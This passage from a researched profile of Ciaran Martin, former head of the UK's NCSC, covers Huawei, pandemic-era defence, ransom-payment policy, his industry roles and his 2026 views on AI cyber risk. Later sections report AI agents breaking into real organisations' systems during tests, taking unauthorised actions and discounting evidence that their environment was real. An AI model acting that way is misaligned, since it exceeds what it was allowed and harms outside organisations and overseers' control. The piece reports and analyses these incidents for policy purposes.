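Australian officials, who had already excluded Huawei, disagreed, arguing that 5G moves functions from the core towards the edge, so a boundary between them gives little protection. The United States also rejected the British judgement. Other critics objected mainly to doing business with a state that was repressing the people of Xinjiang. Martin thought that question was for Parliament to answer, not a technical agency. Tom Tugendhat, who chaired the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee and opposed the decision, told Martin that he had never questioned his professional input, and praised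 Levy's openness. In March nearly 40 Conservative MPs voted against the government on the issue.

In May 2020 the United States barred chipmakers anywhere in the world from using American technology to make Huawei's chip designs. This meant Huawei would have to rebuild its products with unfamiliar parts, and the NCSC concluded that it could no longer vouch for them. On 14 July the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. Ministers expected the January and July restrictions together to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

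Martin's explanation that the advice changed because the technical facts did is credible, since the sanctions came after the January decision. But Washington had restricted exports to Huawei in May 2019, so the NCSC had eight months' warning that the US could cut off the company's supply of parts. The January advice probably judged the risk of sabotage correctly but underestimated the risk to supply. Martin also says that nobody rejected the centre's technical expertise, which is true of British ministers. He accepts that we will never know whether Parliament would have backed the original plan.

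### The pandemic and his departure

In March 2020 much of the country started working from home almost overnight, which Martin described as the kind of unplanned change that any manual on business risk warns against. Within days, criminals began selling fake protective equipment, tests and cures. The NCSC opened a service that anyone could forward suspicious emails to. It quickly received a million reports, and more than 10,000 takedowns followed. Across 2020, the takedown service dealt with 122 phishing campaigns that imitated the NHS, up from 36 the year before, and removed 43 unofficial copies of the NHS contact-tracing app.

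The centre also moved protection towards vaccine researchers. Martin told MPs and peers that the switch to home working had gone "reasonably well", but admitted that he had no measurements. His main evidence was that nobody could name a disaster. He thought British hospitals had probably been lucky to escape a serious ransomware attack in 2020.

He left on 31 August 2020, and Lindy Cameron, a senior civil servant from the Northern Ireland Office, took over that October.

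### Judging the record

Nobody knows how much safer the UK became in those four years, and Martin doesn't claim to. The centre could count the sites it removed but not the people who kept their money as a result. When Lord Harris, a member of the committee, complained that the centre's annual review described many activities but few outcomes, Martin answered, "That is a fair cop," and added that he had not done enough about this while in office.

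The UK's rise from joint eighth to first in the Global Cybersecurity Index, which accounts of Martin's tenure cite, is weak evidence that the country became more secure. The index, published by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, scores countries on whether they have cyber crime laws, a national response team, a strategy, training and international agreements. It gives little indication of whether these measures work. The UK also moved from twelfth in the 2017 edition to first in the next, faster than a country's real security improves.

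Martin volunteered a less flattering comparison, the National Cyber Power Index from Harvard's Belfer Center, on which he said the UK "fares badly in cybersecurity". The index compares 30 countries on capability and intent across seven goals, including surveillance, foreign intelligence, attack, commercial strength and defence. The UK came third overall in 2020, so he presumably meant its standing on defence. A country can do very well on this index by being good at spying. He thought such indices mostly reward well-written strategies and spending, and he had no reason to understate the UK's performance.

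The National Audit Office, where Martin had once worked, provided better evidence in 2019, when it found that the government had "successfully established" the centre. The Cabinet Office had high confidence of achieving only one of the national strategy's 12 intended outcomes by 2021, and that was incident management, which was the NCSC's job. All the Active Cyber Defence projects were on schedule, and the programme's funding had increased because it could show results. But the centre was still estimating how much fraud there was in the first place, so it was unclear whether the 54.5 million blocked emails were most of the problem or very little of it.

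The auditors were much harsher about the wider programme, which the Cabinet Office ran. It had no overall business case, and officials were not yet measuring 107 of its 326 indicators. The Treasury had lent or transferred £169 million, 37% of the first two years' money, to counter-terrorism and other projects. This delayed some of the work on understanding cyber threats, which was one of the NCSC's objectives. Martin later told Parliament that "stable funding" was one reason for the UK's progress. Funding may have felt stable inside the centre, but several departments had to delay or cut back work in 2018 because they did not know how much money they would get.

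His other regrets were about scale. He said the centre had shown that many things could work but had not turned them into "true, national-level defence systems". Active Cyber Defence is the clearest example, because its services went mainly to the public sector until 2020, when the NCSC set up a project to extend them. The scheme for companies to share warnings had attracted fewer businesses than he wanted, and he suspected that many could not see what they would gain by joining. In the government's 2018 survey, only 27% of businesses had a formal cyber security policy. The share of businesses reporting breaches was no guide to progress, because a company that gets better at looking for breaches will find more.

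He was also unhappy with how slowly organisations were replacing 10- to 15-year-old systems, which nobody can fully protect. In January 2021, when asked whether the government had a funded plan to replace its own old systems, he said he didn't know but suspected it didn't.

Nearly six years later the NCSC was still complaining about this. At the November launch of its Annual Review 2026, its current chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed decades of "doing tech on the cheap", the journalist Alexander Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Organisations had kept using systems their makers no longer supported and had put off upgrades to save money. Even hackers linked to foreign states often got in through flaws that already had a fix, as WannaCry had. AI made this more dangerous because it could find old weaknesses very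 quickly, and the NCSC thought it highly likely that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. Experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) adds the centre's estimate that malicious cyber activity costs British organisations almost $20 billion a year.

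It would be unfair to blame Martin for all this, since he left in 2020 and never had the power to order a company to replace anything. But it is evidence against the hope that expert advice and automatic protection would be enough. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, wrote in 2025 that the industry knew how to build secure products but lacked the commercial incentive. Martin and Hannigan had been saying much the same a decade earlier. The government's autumn 2026 budget included a plan to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that their insecure products cause.

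## Oxford, honours and advisory roles since 2020

Martin joined the Blavatnik School of Government in September 2020, straight after leaving the NCSC, as professor of practice in the management of public organisations. Universities give the title "professor of practice" to people whose expertise comes from a career outside academia. He had first visited the school as a guest speaker during the argument over Huawei, when he had answers ready for critics who repeatedly accused the government of being soft on China. He told the school that students who argued "in a highly articulate way" from the Chinese view of the internet asked harder questions.

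His teaching is closely related to his earlier jobs. He helped create a cyber security module for the Master of Public Policy degree, runs workshops on handling crises and giving press conferences, and designed an online course for public sector leaders. In the 2022–23 academic year he became co-director of the degree, responsible for professional skills. His early research plans included a study of cyber security strategy for countries with little money, a comparison of how well states' crisis arrangements worked during COVID-19, and a book on cyber security and public policy.

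### Protecting AI models from theft

In March 2025 the school launched the Oxford Programme for Cyber and Technology Policy, which Martin directs with Brianna Rosen, a former White House official. Its first large project is on how governments and AI companies can prevent the theft of the most advanced models. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training, and can try to remove its safeguards.

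RAND, an American research organisation, had already proposed five levels of protection. A company at the lowest level can keep out amateurs, while one at the highest could withstand a determined operation by the most capable states. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, the Oxford project aimed to estimate the cost of each level, study why AI companies do or don't invest in reaching it, and work out how far governments need to intervene. The cost estimate may be the most useful part, because without it a minister can't tell whether a company that refuses to do more is being negligent or realistic. Martin had met the same incentive problem in government, since much of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the company.

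Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has spent heavily on reducing the risks of AI, funded the project for two years. Martin has nonetheless not become an alarmist about AI.

### Honours and public-interest posts

Martin received a CB in the New Year Honours of 2020 for his international work on cyber security. The letters stand for Companion of the Order of the Bath. The order mostly honours senior officials and military officers, and Companion is the lowest of its three ranks. RUSI's undated profile, *Professor Ciaran Martin CB*, says he has also received honours in Europe, the United States and beyond, but does not name them.

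Martin is a distinguished fellow of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank on defence and security. He has also advised Our Future Health, a research programme that collects health data from millions of British volunteers. He took part in the Ransomware Task Force, a group of officials, companies and researchers that published its recommendations in April 2021.

Martin chairs the technical committee of the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit body that the insurance industry helped to set up and that began work publicly in February 2025. The committee rates major cyber events in the UK from one to five, with five the worst, based on their total cost and the number of organisations affected. The NCSC's incident scale runs in the opposite direction, with category 1 the worst.

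The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shows how the scale works. The company shut down its systems at the start of September 2025 and made no cars for about five weeks. Suppliers lost orders, and dealers could not register vehicles or get parts. In October the committee put the attack in category 3, with an estimated cost to the UK of £1.9 billion and more than 5,000 organisations affected. Jaguar Land Rover bore over half of that cost.

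A quick, independent estimate like this is useful because victims have reasons to keep quiet about their losses and security companies have reasons to exaggerate them. But the committee had to publish before anyone knew how fast production would recover, so it gave a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. The scale also measures financial losses, so an attack that delayed cancer operations at a few hospitals could do terrible harm and still get a low rating.

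### Ransom payments

Martin thinks the law should stop companies from paying ransoms. In January 2021 he told The Guardian that insurers were in effect funding organised crime when they reimbursed victims who had paid. British law already prohibited payments to terrorists, but a company could lawfully pay an ordinary criminal gang and claim the money back from its insurer. He wanted ministers to consider a ban, or at least to consult on one. Two years later, in his newsletter *Ciaran's Crispy Cogitations*, he was still asking for "serious policy work" on the subject, and by February 2024 he was arguing in The Times that payment should be illegal.

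The case for a ban is that paying a ransom can suit one victim but harm everyone else. If a ransom costs £1 million and a month's closure costs £5 million, the company will want to pay, especially if its insurer covers the ransom. But the payment finances the next attack and shows the gang that British companies pay. A ban would make every victim refuse, and criminals would have less reason to attack if they believed it would hold.

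Refusing to pay a ransom is easiest to defend when the gang has stolen data rather than locked it. Medibank, an Australian health insurer whose breach Martin wrote about in his newsletter, refused to pay in 2022, and the criminals published patients' medical details. That was cruel, but paying would have bought only a promise to delete the stolen data.

Opponents of a ban worry more about victims whose systems don't work. A small manufacturer without usable backups may go bankrupt, and a hospital may have to turn patients away. Some victims would pay secretly, and the police would learn less about the gangs. Criminals might also test a new ban by attacking the organisations least able to hold out. The Ransomware Task Force, which included Martin, could not agree on a ban. Research has also cast doubt on his argument about insurance. In 2023, researchers at RUSI reported finding no compelling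 evidence that insured victims were much more likely to pay. Insurers often bring in specialists who can restore systems or negotiate, which may offset the temptation to pay when someone else covers the ransom.

In July 2025 the government said it would ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure, and make other organisations report their intention to pay. This is closer to Martin's position, but it leaves most companies free to pay and may lead criminals to target them. A general ban would cover those companies too, but it would be fair only if the state also helped victims to recover, which would be expensive.

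### Paid roles in the security industry

Martin's commercial work is in the industry he used to advise. RUSI lists him as an adviser to Paladin Capital, an American firm that invests in security companies, and to Garrison Technology, a British company whose hardware lets people open web pages without exposing their own computers. Everfox, an American company, bought Garrison in 2024, so that entry may be out of date. He has also had roles with the UK arm of CyberCX, a consultancy; SANS, which sells security training; Red Sift, which sells email protection; and WithSecure, a Finnish security company. RUSI does not list these four roles, and it is unclear which are current.

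Former senior officials have to seek advice on new jobs for two years after they leave. When Martin left, that advice came from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which usually told people not to use privileged information or lobby the government during that time. It could not block an appointment or punish anyone who ignored it. The government abolished the committee in October 2025 and gave its work on civil servants to the Civil Service Commission. Martin's two years ended in August 2022, and since then he and his employers have been largely responsible for disclosing his interests to readers.

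Martin's commercial work is not always disclosed alongside his writing on cyber security. In June 2025 he wrote on the University of Oxford's website that it was "imperative that the West's private sector cyber security industry continues to thrive". The page introduced him as a professor and a former head of the NCSC but did not mention his commercial work. The claim is reasonable, and many people with no financial interest would agree with it, but readers should still know that he has worked for companies in that industry. His work with Red Sift raises a similar issue, because the company sells help with DMARC, the standard against forged email that the NCSC urged on public bodies when he ran it. He supported DMARC long before he could have earned anything from it, which makes a corrupt motive implausible, but the overlap is still worth disclosing.

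Martin's views on AI only partly match the interests of the security industry, where he holds paid roles. He has spent much of 2026 telling customers to calm down, although security companies sell more when customers are frightened. But he also argues that AI companies should bear more of the responsibility for the problems they create, which the security industry would welcome.

### Will the balance hold under AI?

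In the June 2025 essay *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?*, Martin asked why cyber attacks had done so much damage without causing a catastrophe. WannaCry and NotPetya, a Russian operation a few weeks later, together cost more than $10 billion, but neither was the "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that an American defence secretary had warned of.

Part of his answer was that people seldom trust computers alone with human safety. When Britain's air traffic control system failed in August 2023, airlines cancelled many flights, but every plane already in the air landed safely. Trains are supposed to stop when their signals fail. He called healthcare "the glaring exception". The same month, King's College Hospital in London confirmed that a 2024 ransomware attack on its blood-testing supplier had contributed to a patient's death.

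He also thought that very few groups could carry out the worst attacks. The Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme took years of preparation, skilled people and some luck. States capable of such attacks also have reasons to hold back. American officials believe that China could badly damage American infrastructure but is unlikely to try outside a serious confrontation. Defenders can also use most of the attackers' tools. Both sides scan the internet for computers with known flaws, and when someone discovers malicious code, security companies can publish a fix for everybody.

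Martin expected the scarcity of capable attackers to be the protection that AI strained most. In his view AI created no "magical new weapons", but it made attacks cheaper and easier, and a terrorist group would not weigh the consequences as Beijing does. He thought societies could still choose whether to leave safety to computers, and the slow arrival of driverless cars suggested that they were choosing carefully. He therefore put his hopes in defenders keeping up with attackers.

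This last hope is weaker than it looks, because a tool that finds a flaw helps an attacker at once but helps a defender only after someone has written a repair and every user has installed it, as WannaCry had shown. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, the journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reported a related warning from Dave Chismon of the NCSC that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could.

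### Mocking the alarm

By the summer of 2026, Martin was more worried about exaggeration. Anthropic and OpenAI had held back powerful models from general release because of what hackers might do with them, and both companies then disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In July, Martin published a post on "the New Wave of Cyber FUD". FUD, short for "fear, uncertainty and doubt", is the security industry's term for alarm that helps to sell something. In August, he published another post on the lessons of the testing failures.

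In September, Martin (2026) parodied an industry newsletter in *Welcome to FUD-tier AI!*. He mocked a letter, led by OpenAI and signed by more than 100 companies, which warned that time was running out to improve cyber defences. He did so because OpenAI's own agents had just attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He also mocked Anthropic for promising to run its tests by default in sandboxes (closed environments cut off from the internet), which malware researchers had been doing for about 15 years. He complained that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had investigated the OpenAI incident without input from any cyber security expert.

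Eight days later, Martin (2026) made the same case seriously in *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security*. He separated two dangers that people were conflating: criminals and hostile states using AI to attack, and AI agents doing damage that nobody had asked for. He thought the evidence of real damage from attackers' use of AI was "incredibly thin". Advanced models were still expensive and hard for criminals to get, and some security teams were complaining about fixing AI-discovered bugs that hardly mattered. He credited the AI companies with releasing their strongest models cautiously.

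News reports at the time supported him on the facts, since the surge in patches had not yet brought a matching rise in attacks. Alexander Martin wrote that in most of the summer's test incidents, the models had got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. But a quiet summer was only weak evidence about the following year, because the most capable models were just months old and the best intruders try not to be noticed.

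### Who answers for an AI agent?

Two people Martin respects had told him they were more worried about the agents. Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, thought misaligned AI was a more pressing issue than cyber crime. Rosen, Martin's co-director at Oxford, added that Western governments might lose control of the AI tools in their own cyber operations. Martin was wary of accepting this, but said if it was even partly true, it was "insane" to have more to fear from our own models than from our enemies.

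Martin's remedy is to hold suppliers responsible for what their products do, a principle he takes from the Code of Hammurabi. Under those Babylonian laws, a builder could be put to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. Martin asked the AI companies to use their next public letter to propose a workable system of legal accountability for what their agents do online.

At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had blamed the incidents on a failure of operational security, which is close to Martin's view. But it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

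Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published the day before Martin's Babylon essay, examined four cases in which the company's models got into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It judged their conduct misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though they had not tried to hide what they were doing.

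A properly sealed sandbox would have prevented all four, so Martin was right to treat basic testing practice as a large part of the problem, but it can't be the whole problem. In a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), testers had deliberately given an Anthropic model internet access, and it took actions they had not authorised. Paying customers also connect agents to the internet, because many of the jobs they want done require it, and in those cases the model's own judgement matters as much as the restrictions placed on it.

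The finding of misalignment strengthens Martin's case for accountability, since a company that had to pay for the damage would have a reason to fix both its test systems and its models. It also shows why the rules would be hard to write. An outside partner had built the tests in all four of Anthropic's cases. With a commercial agent, the developer trains the model, another company may build the product, and a customer gives the instructions. Customers can be careless if the developer is liable for everything, but limiting its liability to negligence would force victims to prove what went wrong inside a system that its makers do not fully understand. Martin left these choices to the AI companies. They know the technology best, but they would be drafting the rules for their own liability, so legislators should treat any proposal as a starting point for negotiation.

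### The December 2026 warning

On 1 December 2026 his old organisation, the NCSC, warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in AI had changed the risk for every organisation. The warning followed a test by AISI, which had built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models broke through without human help in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model failed every time.

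GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer of the two, typically needed about 15 hours and $168, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC warned against reading the test as proof that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, and thought such attacks would probably be detectable. But it thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could get into some British company networks, especially those that fell short of its basic standards. It told organisations to take whatever they could off the internet and patch the rest within hours.

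This weakens Martin's argument that cost and access will hold attackers back, though it doesn't refute what he wrote in September about the damage done so far. The NCSC's advice is still mostly the basic security he has always recommended. A gang that demands millions in ransom can easily afford $168. Access remains a barrier while the strongest models run only on their makers' computers, where the company can refuse a request or close an account. But the NCSC expects models that anyone can download to reach similar ability during 2027, and criminals could run those themselves without an account that a company could close.
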